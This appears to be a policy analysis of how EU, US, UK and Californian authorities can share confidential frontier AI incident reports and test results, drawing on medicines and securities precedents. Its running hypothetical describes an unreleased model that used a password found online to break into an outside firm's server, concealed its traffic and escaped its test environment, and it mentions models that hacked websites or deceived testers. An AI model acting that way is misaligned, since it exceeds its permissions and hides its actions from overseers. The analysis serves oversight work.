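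Signing with a whole department might reduce the risk. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls, and these already apply to frontier models. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. An arrangement with the department could name CAISI as the unit that reads the reports. A developer would object that CAISI itself still does not do the regulating. UK AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is a weaker candidate because it leaves most enforcement to separate regulators such as Ofcom.

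Cal OES looks more like a regulator. It administers a compulsory reporting system and can decide whether a federal standard may replace California's, although only the Attorney General can sue. But the phrase "of third countries" is a problem for Cal OES, because the grammar allows the required arrangement to be with either the country or its authority. If it must be with the country, the federal government would have to sign or approve it, and that government has spent two years trying to displace state AI laws. If an arrangement with the authority is enough, the AI Office could sign with Cal OES directly. A state body can at least make promises to a European one, as California's privacy agency did in 2024 when it signed a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart.

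New York's office can more plausibly be called "regulatory" because it is part of the state's financial regulator, but it probably has no role in the example.

### What the EU has with other governments

There is no public sign of an arrangement under Article 78(5) with any country. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU's AI links with twelve partners and describes broader partnerships. The EU works on AI with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through Digital Partnerships. Its Trade and Technology Council with the United States is no longer active, but in April 2026 the Commission was discussing a new dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets. The survey's summary lists no comparable framework with the UK.

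Singapore has come closest to this. In November 2024 it signed an administrative arrangement with the Commission that covers information exchange, joint testing, benchmarks and standards for general-purpose models, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). An agreement to exchange information does not by itself guarantee that the other side will protect a company's secrets. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), names as partners both the country's AI safety institute, which is part of a university, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media. The AI Office could therefore add a confidentiality annex with the Authority, which is clearly a regulator, and let the institute help it under the same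 terms.

The AI Office also tests models jointly with foreign institutes. In July 2025, it and two other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Joint testing builds familiarity between technical staff but does not give them a right to read each other's files.

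Institutes outside the EU can share information less formally. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the British and Canadian institutes would focus more on sharing information about frontier AI risks and capabilities. Neither institute is bound by Article 78(5), so the information they can share depends mainly on domestic law and their promises to developers.

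In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). She had also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, despite American resistance to an international agreement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A new international body would not automatically get access to EU reports, because it would not be an authority "of a third country". Its founders would need to give it access in a treaty, or EU lawmakers would need to amend the Act.

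### Fourteen years of sharing medicines files

The FDA and the EU's medicines authorities already exchange unredacted files on products worth billions, including inspection reports that describe how a company makes a drug. AI officials are only discussing this kind of exchange. The medicines regulators took from 2003 to 2017 to reach this level of sharing.

By default, US regulations treat a foreign official like any member of the public, but they make exceptions. One lets the FDA share confidential commercial information if the foreign agency states in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information and promises not to disclose it. The FDA must also find that sharing serves public health or get the company's consent. Inspection reports contain many trade secrets about manufacturing, which the FDA can't share under this rule without the company's written agreement, except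 in a narrow case involving visiting scientists.

Congress changed this in July 2012. Section 379(c) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the FDA give trade secrets to a foreign government once its Commissioner has certified that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The Commissioner cannot delegate that decision. The foreign government must also sign a written agreement, and even then the FDA may send trade secrets in only two situations. It can send factory inspection information if the recipient has the power to obtain it anyway and will use it only for civil regulatory purposes. It can send other trade secrets for an investigation, or to prompt one, if it reasonably believes that a drug could well cause serious harm or death.

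| Date | What changed | What the FDA still withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2003 | The Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA sign a confidentiality arrangement for commercial information | Manufacturing trade secrets, and so full inspection reports |
| September 2010 | The EMA and the FDA sign commitments of indefinite duration | The same |
| July 2012 | Congress allows trade secrets to go to certified governments | The same, until a certification and an agreement exist |
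| August 2017 | The FDA may send full inspection reports to the Commission and the EMA | Unredacted reports for national inspectorates that have not signed their own commitments |

The dates come from EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* and *20 years EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation* (2023). The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union* confirms that the arrangements before 2017 did not allow the FDA to share full reports.

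The five years between the statute and the signature are the most discouraging part, because the agencies had already been exchanging files for nine years and had posted liaison officials to each other's offices since 2009. Even after the 2017 commitment, the FDA still had to sign a similar document with each EU country before sending unredacted reports to national inspectors, as Brennan (2017) reported in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*. The FDA publishes the one for Romania's medicines agency, for example. A frontier AI arrangement with the Commission might likewise not cover the German authority that most needed the report.

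### Securities regulators and bank supervisors

Securities regulators chose one common arrangement instead of dozens of separate ones. The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) lets a regulator investigating an offence such as insider dealing ask a foreign counterpart for trading and bank records. The counterpart sends what it has on file and, where necessary, uses its own powers to get the rest.

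The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Exchanges of information under it rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. IOSCO's 2026 work plan counts 131 signatories, and Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) names Belize's regulator as the latest to join. IOSCO's membership rules encouraged this growth, because a regulator must sign to become a full member. Before it can sign, a team of other regulators must check that its domestic law gives it the necessary powers. A newer, enhanced version of the memorandum provides stronger investigative powers, and three regulators joined its 27 signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*.

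IOSCO's multilateral approach would suit frontier AI in one respect. Authorities in dozens of countries are interested in the same handful of American companies, and the AI Office's small staff cannot negotiate dozens of separate arrangements. Article 78(5) expressly permits multilateral arrangements.

The EU examines the recipient's law more closely for banks. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors in the EU may conclude cooperation agreements with foreign supervisors only if the information will be subject to professional secrecy at least equivalent to the EU's. They may send information they received from another member state to a foreign supervisor only if the authority that supplied it expressly agrees. The European Banking Authority assesses foreign supervisors' secrecy rules for the groups that jointly oversee cross-border banks. It publishes a list of the supervisors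 whose rules it considers equivalent, so a supervisor in one member state can rely on those assessments.

The EU uses the same standard in its newest financial rules. The *Template document for cooperation arrangements* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is a model text for sharing information about crypto-assets with foreign supervisors. Under the template, everyone who works or has worked for either authority must be bound by secrecy. Exceptions to secrecy in the foreign country's law must be at least equivalent to those in EU or national law.

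The AI Office could copy this test even though Article 78(5) requires only adequacy. It would then have an answer to a developer who cited *Schrems*, but some useful partners might fail the test. For example, an authority in a country with a broad public-records law could protect an incident report adequately without matching the EU's rules on everything else.

### Drafting the arrangement

The medicines, securities and crypto-asset texts supply most of the clauses that an AI arrangement needs. None of the three is intended to create binding legal obligations, but Article 78(5) requires the arrangement to "guarantee" confidentiality. That guarantee must therefore come from the recipient's own law, which the arrangement should name at the start. For example, in its 2017 commitment to the EU, the FDA listed the statutes that let it protect non-public information, including FOIA's exemptions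 and the Trade Secrets Act.

The clause on scope should cover models that the developer has never released. The medicines commitments apply to drugs before and after they reach the market. Without similar wording, every transfer about an internal model would reopen the dispute over whether the AI Act covers such models. The clause should also list the documents it covers, including incident reports, Model Reports, internal-use risk summaries and test results. Two of IOSCO's terms are worth adding. The first bars an authority from refusing help just because the conduct would be lawful in its own country, which matters because California and the EU define incidents differently. Under the second, authorities undertake to make reasonable efforts to volunteer useful information. Otherwise, a foreign authority would have to request a report about a model it didn't know existed.

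The precedents differ on how recipients may use the information. IOSCO's signatories may use it for the purpose stated in the request and for closely related ones, including criminal prosecutions. The crypto-asset template limits recipients to the stated purpose unless the sender consents to another. The AI Office should prefer the stricter rule. It could allow the recipient to assess the named model, reduce its risks and warn people in danger, and require consent for anything else. This would bar an intelligence agency from using a description of the German break-in to carry out a similar one. A ban on using the report to prosecute the developer would probably also make companies more candid.

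Onward sharing needs especially careful wording because CAISI works with a taskforce of other agencies. In the EU's half of the 2017 exchange, also published by the FDA, the Commission and the EMA may pass trade secrets only to national authorities that have their own arrangements with the FDA, and must promptly inform the FDA when they do. Spain's medicines agency accepted a stricter limit on sharing with its regional authorities. According to the FDA, it will give them information only in general terms, with non-public details removed, after the FDA has agreed to the text. CAISI could use the same method to tell Cal OES something useful without handing over the European report.

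The Cyber Resilience Act has a stricter rule on disclosure than the AI Act. From 11 December 2027, nobody may disclose confidential information exchanged under the Cyber Resilience Act without the prior agreement of the national authority that supplied it. The AI Act requires consultation at most. If Germany had sent the AI Office its own findings about the break-in, the AI Office could have heard Germany's objections and sent the findings to Washington anyway. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's rule, Germany could have stopped the transfer. An AI arrangement should require the sender's written agreement and specify that taskforce members and state agencies count as third parties.

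The FDA and the EU authorities made unequal promises about public-records requests in their medicines exchange. The FDA promised not to publish EU information without written authorisation from its owner or a statement from the EU that it was no longer confidential. The EU authorities promised only to rely "in good faith" on the exceptions in the EU's access-to-documents regulation, because the courts ultimately decide what those exceptions cover. This replaced a simpler promise in FDA's *DG SANCO Europe* (2005), a letter in which the Commission's health department agreed to consult the FDA whenever anyone requested FDA information. An AI arrangement should include both the good-faith promise and the promise to consult, so that the sender hears of a request in time to explain which passages are dangerous.

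CAISI would also have to fix a gap in its protection of information from foreign officials. When foreign officials give the FDA trade secrets or confidential commercial information for cooperative work, FDA regulations protect it as if the company had submitted it directly. CAISI has no such regulation and would depend on FOIA's general exemptions.

No arrangement can promise that a court or legislature will never see a report. IOSCO's signatories must notify the sender before complying with a legally enforceable demand, and must assert any available exemption. The FDA promises to inform the EU promptly and to try to keep the disclosure from becoming public. The EU authorities' promise in return is weaker, because they first ask the court or parliament for permission to tell the FDA. CAISI can realistically commit to warning the AI Office when a congressional committee demands a report.

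The precedents contain little on physical and digital security. They rely on the recipient's legal authority and track record, and do not specify how to store a file. That may be enough for a drug company's production process, because a leak would mainly hurt the company, but leaking an unpatched method of escaping a test environment could hurt many other people. The AI Office should therefore specify approved systems, a list of named readers, an access log and a deletion date. For the most sensitive passages, it could borrow the FDA's rule on visiting scientists, who may see trade secrets during a joint review if the FDA keeps physical control of the documents. Each visitor signs a confidentiality commitment and declares that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. A similar declaration would be sensible for AI testers, who may own shares in a laboratory or be about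 to join one.

A breach has few formal consequences in any of these texts. The medicines commitments warn that a public disclosure could seriously jeopardise future cooperation. After notice and a hearing, IOSCO can end the participation of a regulator that is no longer willing or able to comply. Neither consequence helps once a dangerous method has leaked. An AI arrangement should require the recipient to report a suspected leak within a day, so that the developer can fix the fault and the AI Office can suspend further transfers.

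Signatories to IOSCO's arrangement can leave with 30 days' notice, but they must keep the information they have already received confidential. The FDA and the EU must tell each other about changes in their laws that would affect their promises. A similar clause would be valuable in an arrangement with the United States, where several bills in Congress could change who receives frontier AI reports.

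The arrangement also has to leave time for the developer to be heard before a report is transferred. IOSCO's memorandum gives private parties no right to block a request, but the AI Office would still have to respect EU case law. In *SEP*, the Court required a hearing before the Commission sent business secrets to the Dutch government, and it would probably expect at least as much before a transfer to the US government.

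### Where the precedents fail

Medicines regulators share files about products that they both regulate. If a company sells a drug in America and Europe, the FDA and its European counterparts can each inspect the factory and demand the records. Section 379(c) reflects this by requiring that the recipient of inspection secrets have the authority to obtain them otherwise. Sharing saves a second inspection, and the company loses very little because the second regulator could have inspected the factory itself.

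IOSCO makes the same assumption when it vets applicants' legal powers, and bank supervisors usually oversee different parts of the same group. Frontier AI authorities are much less alike. CAISI cannot demand an incident report from anyone. If a company chose not to tell CAISI about the break-in and the AI Office then sent CAISI the report, the company might respond by giving CAISI less access to its next model.

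CAISI's and UK AISI's agreements with developers may also forbid them to send anything back to the AI Office. The Office might ask for documents on a purely internal model, which it has no power to demand itself if the developer is right about the Act's scope. Under the FDA's rule for inspection secrets, that lack of power alone would rule out the transfer.

California is the exception because Cal OES and the AI Office can both receive compulsory reports about the same model and incident. This makes them more like the FDA and the EMA than any other pair in the example. But Cal OES is also the body least certain to count as an authority "of a third country", and California's transfer clause does not include foreign governments.

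The precedents are still useful despite these differences. The FDA can warn a foreign government of serious harm if there are reasonable grounds to fear it, even if that government lacks parallel powers. An AI arrangement could similarly send full reports to authorities that can compel similar ones, and give a testing institute confidential details when a model posed a serious and specific danger. Developers would find it harder to object to this than to routine copying.

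### Sending the February report abroad

Unless an arrangement is in force by February 2027, the AI Office should not send the confidential incident report to CAISI, UK AISI or Cal OES. Even if it signed one with CAISI and UK AISI, there would be some doubt about whether they are regulatory authorities. Without an arrangement, the AI Office can still tell all three agencies that a model used a password it found online to reach an outside company's server and concealed its traffic, as long as the Office does not identify the developer or the unfixed fault.

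For the details, the AI Office should ask the developer to send the report to Cal OES itself. Article 78 does not stop a company from disclosing its own information, and the developer is already writing to Cal OES, so the request adds little extra work. If the developer instead consents to the AI Office sending the copy, that removes most of the trade-secret objection, though the AI Office would still have to consider public security.

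The AI Office could meanwhile propose an arrangement limited to this incident. It could follow the model of the EMA, which makes ad hoc "working arrangements" of limited scope and duration for specific public-health needs, according to its *International arrangements*. A short text that covers one incident, lists the readers and sets a deletion date would be far easier to agree on than a general arrangement. The Department of Commerce would be the safest American signatory.

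Relying on the developer to forward its reports is a weakness if the authorities suspect that it has told them different things. The company writes its European and Californian reports for different legal tests, and it will choose which version to forward. CAISI and UK AISI can only request reports from the developer, but authorities with compulsory powers can compel the developer to supply them. The AI Office can require a copy of the Californian report if the Act covers the model, and California's Attorney General can demand the European one in an investigation.

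## Passing test results and reports between the United States and the United Kingdom

CAISI and UK AISI can communicate without an arrangement under the EU AI Act, and no law on frontier AI governs what they exchange. Both get information through agreements with developers, so what they can share depends largely on the terms of those agreements, which are not public.

To continue the example, suppose that CAISI tested an early version of the research model in autumn 2026, and that Cal OES sends CAISI the incident report in spring 2027. UK AISI, which has never had access to the model, asks CAISI for both the test results and the report.

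### What developers have agreed to

In August 2024, the US institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. The companies therefore knew from the start that British officials might learn about weaknesses in their models. But that doesn't amount to consent to share their documents with the British institute, because the two institutes can agree on advice without exchanging files.

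*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding. A company might therefore be unable to sue over a broken promise, but the Trade Secrets Act would still apply to CAISI's staff.

The 2024 terms are now out of date, so officials can no longer rely on their wording. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement says the agreements support information-sharing but does not mention Britain or any other foreign partner. That omission is only weak evidence that the agreements themselves leave out foreign partners.

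NIST has announced these agreements but has not published their text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether CAISI may share material with a foreign institute, whether the developer must approve each transfer, or who approves publication. They also cannot tell whether the terms differ for a model used only internally and one about to go on sale.

The CAISI official who receives UK AISI's request can read the agreement, and should start with its definition of confidential information. If the definition covers only material from the developer, CAISI has more freedom to share its own test scores. If it also covers anything CAISI learned through access to the model, CAISI needs the same consent to share the scores as it does to share the developer's documents.

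The British terms are also mostly private. The government has published broad memorandums with several developers, but these describe shared aims, not detailed conditions for access to unreleased models. The AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The company deals with both institutes, so it would be a good candidate for a standing waiver that lets them compare results.

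### Joint tests in 2024 and parallel tests in 2025

The US and UK governments signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says that the two countries' AI safety institutes intend to share information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts means that agreements with developers take priority, so neither institute can use the memorandum to override a company's refusal. The governments planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model, according to the summary and a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement.

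In late 2024 the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They gave Anthropic their findings on Sonnet before the company released it, and later published joint reports on both models. The institutes described their tests as separate but complementary.

The institutes clearly pooled their findings, but the announcements do not establish that either gave the other a developer's confidential documents. They may have had no need to, because each company could supply both institutes directly. It is also unclear from the announcements whether the companies had to approve publication. The tests show that developers will sometimes let two governments examine the same unreleased model, but they are a weaker precedent for the example, in which only one institute has had access.

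In 2025, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tested the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI models. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI reported that September that CAISI had looked for security flaws in the company's ChatGPT agent, while UK AISI had tried to get around safeguards against biological misuse.

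When the institutes divide the work like this, they have more to gain from exchanging results. But an exchange could give one institute information that the developer had chosen to share only with the other, so the developer should agree to the exchange before testing begins.

### The interruption of September 2026

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of a model's pre-release tests for the first time. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic said only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to expand access.

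Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to three models launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

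US officials cited national priority, not the companies' confidentiality, as their reason. They wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) adds in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

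*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun at least two weeks earlier.

Butcher calls the White House's intervention an order, while most other accounts call it a request. A request does not legally prevent sharing, but this made little practical difference to UK AISI, which could not insist on access without new legislation. CAISI would also have found it awkward to send the UK its results on a model that the White House wanted to withhold.

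The institutes still appear to be working together. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI's new name, as a partner. A waiver that names either institute should therefore also cover its successors. The same post says that UK AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, which suggests it will continue to depend on their consent.

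### What British law allows and protects

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute. The department does not need a specific statutory power to send a report to the US government, because a British minister can generally do anything a private person can do unless the law forbids it. But contracts, data-protection law and the duty of confidence all limit what the department can send.

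The UK Supreme Court applied that duty to a public body in *Ingenious Media v HMRC* (2016). A senior tax official had discussed a film-investment company and its founder with two journalists in an off-the-record briefing. The Court held that this breached the tax authority's duty of confidentiality. It also endorsed the general principle that a public body should use confidential information only for the purpose for which it received it.

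If a developer gives UK AISI details of a safeguard to test, UK AISI could more easily justify sharing them with CAISI for the same test than with an intelligence agency that wanted to defeat similar safeguards. It would still need to check its agreement with the developer.

British regulators often have statutes that list who may receive companies' information and make other disclosures a crime. UK AISI has no such statute, but its staff are civil servants, who commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state. This would cover a CAISI report, but a document that came directly from a developer would be covered only if it fell into another protected category, such as defence.

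Anyone can ask the department for UK AISI's documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Three exemptions matter most.

| Exemption | What it covers | Does the Act require a public-interest test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 41, information given in confidence | Information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence over which a person could sue | No, but the public interest can be a defence to such a claim |
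| Section 43, commercial interests | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |
| Section 27, international relations | Information whose release would be likely to harm relations with another state, and confidential information obtained from that state | Yes |

Section 27 is the best fit for a CAISI report. If UK AISI accepted the report in confidence, the department could withhold it without showing that its release would harm relations with the United States, but would still have to weigh the public interest. The section also covers territories outside the UK, so it could arguably protect a document supplied by Cal OES.

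Section 41 would not normally protect scores that UK AISI produced, because the institute did not obtain them from anyone else. It might not protect an access agreement either. In a 2006 case about Ryanair's contract with the council that owned Derry's airport, a tribunal held that a concluded contract was not information obtained from the other party. A journalist may therefore have a better chance of obtaining UK AISI's agreement with a developer than the developer's files. The department could still rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, but it would have to justify each part it withheld.

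### Export controls and classification

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a person can export controlled technology by emailing it abroad or by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules call the second case a "deemed export". The 2024 memorandum proposed exploring staff exchanges, and these could raise an export-control problem if, for example, a British scientist on secondment to CAISI read a file containing controlled technology in Maryland.

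The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models required a licence even for the company's own foreign employees to access them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

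A follow-up letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. If the Commerce Department imposed similar controls on the research model, UK AISI would need to be on such a list or covered by a licence before testing the model, even if the developer consented.

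A test report is easier to send than a model. The regulations define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item. A table of scores, or a statement that the model altered a log, would rarely meet that definition. A description of a new training method might meet it, unless someone had already published the method. CAISI should put such details in a separate annex and ask the Commerce Department's export-control bureau about the annex, so that it can send the scores without waiting for the bureau's answer.

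Classified results are harder to share. The agency responsible for the information must authorise its release to the UK, and British readers need the right clearance and approved systems. The two countries have exchanged classified information for decades under a general security agreement, so they already have procedures. A marking on the document can list the countries allowed to see it, which also settles some questions about sharing it further.

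US law treats nuclear-weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, without anyone having to classify it. Britain can receive some of it under a 1958 defence agreement. If CAISI's test showed that the research model could help design a nuclear weapon, the details would probably go to British defence officials, and UK AISI might not receive them.

Classification could help protect information that UK AISI sends to the US government. CAISI has no equivalent of the FDA regulation that protects foreign officials' information, but US officials can classify information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. Under the classification rules, unauthorised disclosure of such information is presumed to damage national security. State officials without clearance could not read the classified information, just as they could not read CAISI's own classified results.

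### The Federal Trade Commission's files

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide documents and has explicit power to share them abroad. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

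The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC's files could therefore contain more about internal models than CAISI has obtained by agreement, although the investigation focuses on harm to consumers.

The SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share such files with foreign law-enforcement agencies without the company's consent. The foreign agency must have legal authority to investigate or enforce the law. It must also show that it can keep the files confidential, and certify that it will do so and will use them only for official law enforcement.

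The agency must be investigating fraud, deception or a practice substantially similar to one that the FTC polices. Serious criminal cases covered by a legal-assistance treaty can also qualify, with the US Attorney General's approval. Congress last extended the Act in 2020, and the power will expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, is the British agency that most clearly qualifies to receive the files. It might request them if a developer had told British customers that its models could not escape their test environments, but its own records showed that they could. The UK's data-protection regulator, which signed a memorandum with the FTC in 2014, could qualify in a case about misleading privacy promises. The National Crime Agency might qualify under the criminal route if it were investigating hacking.

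UK AISI would not qualify because it has no legal powers of investigation or enforcement. The CMA also could not simply forward the file, because the Enterprise Act 2002 lets it share protected information to help another body perform functions under certain laws, and UK AISI has no such functions. The CMA could ask UK AISI for technical help with the CMA's own investigation, but UK AISI could then use the file only for that work, not for its general research on models.

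The SAFE WEB Act would help little with the February break-in. The developer has not sold the research model to anyone, and the hacking of an engineering firm is not an obvious consumer-protection case. The FTC may not have opened a file on it.

Another federal body might have such a report. In October 2026, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report security incidents immediately, according to Curi. The FTC's chair co-chairs the task force, but that does not make the task force's reports FTC files or let it use the FTC's power to share them.

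### Onward sharing with Australia and the international network

Suppose CAISI tells UK AISI that the research model can hide its network traffic. The Australian AI Safety Institute would want to know this too, and the finding is clearly the kind of information that it and UK AISI have agreed to share. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a UK government announcement from May 2026, says the agreement covers information on frontier AI capabilities, research findings and good practice in testing.

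CAISI is not a party to the British–Australian memorandum, and the memorandum does not release UK AISI from promises it has made to CAISI or a developer. UK AISI should ask CAISI before sharing a finding with the Australians, and if the developer consented only to sharing with Britain, CAISI should ask the developer. The memorandum also allows staff exchanges, so an Australian working at UK AISI might read the finding without anyone sending it to Australia. CAISI should state in its covering letter whether such staff may have access.

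Sharing with the wider network of institutes is riskier. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its inaugural meeting, members committed to share research findings and results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to withhold them.

Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should not send pre-release test results to the international network of AI safety institutes by default, though they might share them with trusted allies. If the institutes share too widely, companies may stop giving them information. This risk is greater because the network includes the EU AI Office. A developer might accept CAISI discussing a weakness with UK AISI but object if the same finding could prompt questions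 from an authority that can fine it.

The network is better suited to developing test methods and comparing results on public models. CAISI could use a public model to show other institutes how to detect hidden network traffic without revealing that an unreleased model had produced such traffic in February.

### Answering UK AISI's request

CAISI can send some of what UK AISI wants, but it should treat each document separately.

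| Material | Can CAISI send it? | Best next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report from Cal OES | Not without the developer's consent and Cal OES's agreement | Ask the developer to send its own copy |
| CAISI's test scores for the early version | Yes, if the developer's agreement allows it and they are not classified or export-controlled | Check the agreement, then ask for a waiver if necessary |
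| Documents the developer supplied for the test | Only with the developer's consent, and perhaps an export licence | Request only the parts UK AISI needs |
| General warning about the hacking technique | Yes, if it omits classified details, the developer's identity and any unfixed fault | Send it immediately |

CAISI has to ask Cal OES before sharing the incident report further, and Cal OES might hesitate because California's transfer clause does not include foreign authorities. The developer avoids this problem by sending the report directly.

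The developer could also sign one waiver that lets the two institutes exchange their results on the research model. It should name the documents, allow UK AISI to use them to look for similar behaviour in other models, and require consent before either institute shares them with anyone else, including members of the TRAINS taskforce. The institutes could then discuss follow-up tests without asking for permission each time.

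UK AISI would learn more by testing the version involved in the break-in, since CAISI's scores come from an earlier one. The developer could voluntarily offer access to that version, but the White House might again ask the developer to wait, and an export-control letter could forbid sharing it.

If the developer refuses to cooperate, UK AISI cannot compel it to provide the model or the report. No other British body has an obvious claim to them, because the victim is German and the developer has no staff or servers in the UK. That might change if the victim were a British power company. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to tighten the rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. A British authority might then have the victim's account, but UK AISI would still need the developer or CAISI to explain what the model had done.

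## Choosing what to share and in what form

When the law allows an official to share a report, the official still has to decide how much of it to send. For example, Cal OES may give CAISI the February incident report, but it doesn't have to send the whole report. Federal cyber defenders may only need to know that a model logged in with a password it found online and hid its traffic. Anyone judging whether the developer can supervise its research model needs much more detail, some of which is too dangerous to email.

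### Seven forms of sharing

In the table, "exposure" means the added risk that secrets or dangerous details reach someone who should not have them.

| Form | What the receiving authority can do | What it cannot check | Time | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full copy | Form its own view and compare the report with others it holds | Anything the developer left out | Days, plus time to hear objections | High: every secret has another holder |
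| Redacted copy | Act on the facts that remain | Whether the missing passages would change its view | Days or weeks of expert editing | Lower, if the editor catches every dangerous passage |
| Summary of findings | Set priorities and warn others | The evidence, and the judgement of whoever wrote the summary | Days | Low, though a conclusion can be sensitive too |
| Viewing in a secure room | Read everything and put questions to the holder | Details it did not note or think to ask about | Weeks to arrange | No new copy, but readers remember what they saw |
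| Joint testing | Test the developer's claims about what the model can do | How the developer supervises the model day to day | Weeks or months | High: testers need the model, and their results are new secrets |
| Bare alert that a report exists | Ask the developer or the holder for it | Everything in the report | Hours | Very low, but it may reveal an unannounced model |
| Second filing by the developer | Hold its own original and question the developer directly | Whether the other authority received the same text | Days, if the developer is willing | Similar to a full copy |

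The choice depends mainly on what the receiving authority has to decide. To warn power companies about a technique, it needs only a paragraph describing it. To open an investigation, it needs a document it can cite, which usually means a full copy or a report filed directly with it. If it wants to know whether the developer's safeguards work, documents alone may not be enough.

Even a full copy contains only the developer's account. The quarterly risk summary that Cal OES receives condenses an assessment that the state never sees, so CAISI could read the whole summary and still not know how the company had tested its monitoring. California's incident reports are so short that redacting them protects little. Redaction matters more for the EU's reports, which include root-cause analyses.

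Redacting a report also takes skill. An emergency-management office could easily leave in a sentence that identifies an unfixed fault, or cut the detail another agency needs to recognise the attack. Cal OES would do better to have the developer propose the cuts, with a reason for each, and then decide which to accept.

The European Commission uses secure rooms in competition cases. A company's outside lawyers and economists read other companies' confidential data on the Commission's premises. They take no copies, and Commission staff check their written report before it leaves. CAISI staff could read the February report in Sacramento on similar terms. But showing someone a document still discloses it, so a secure room does not give Cal OES a legal power it lacks.

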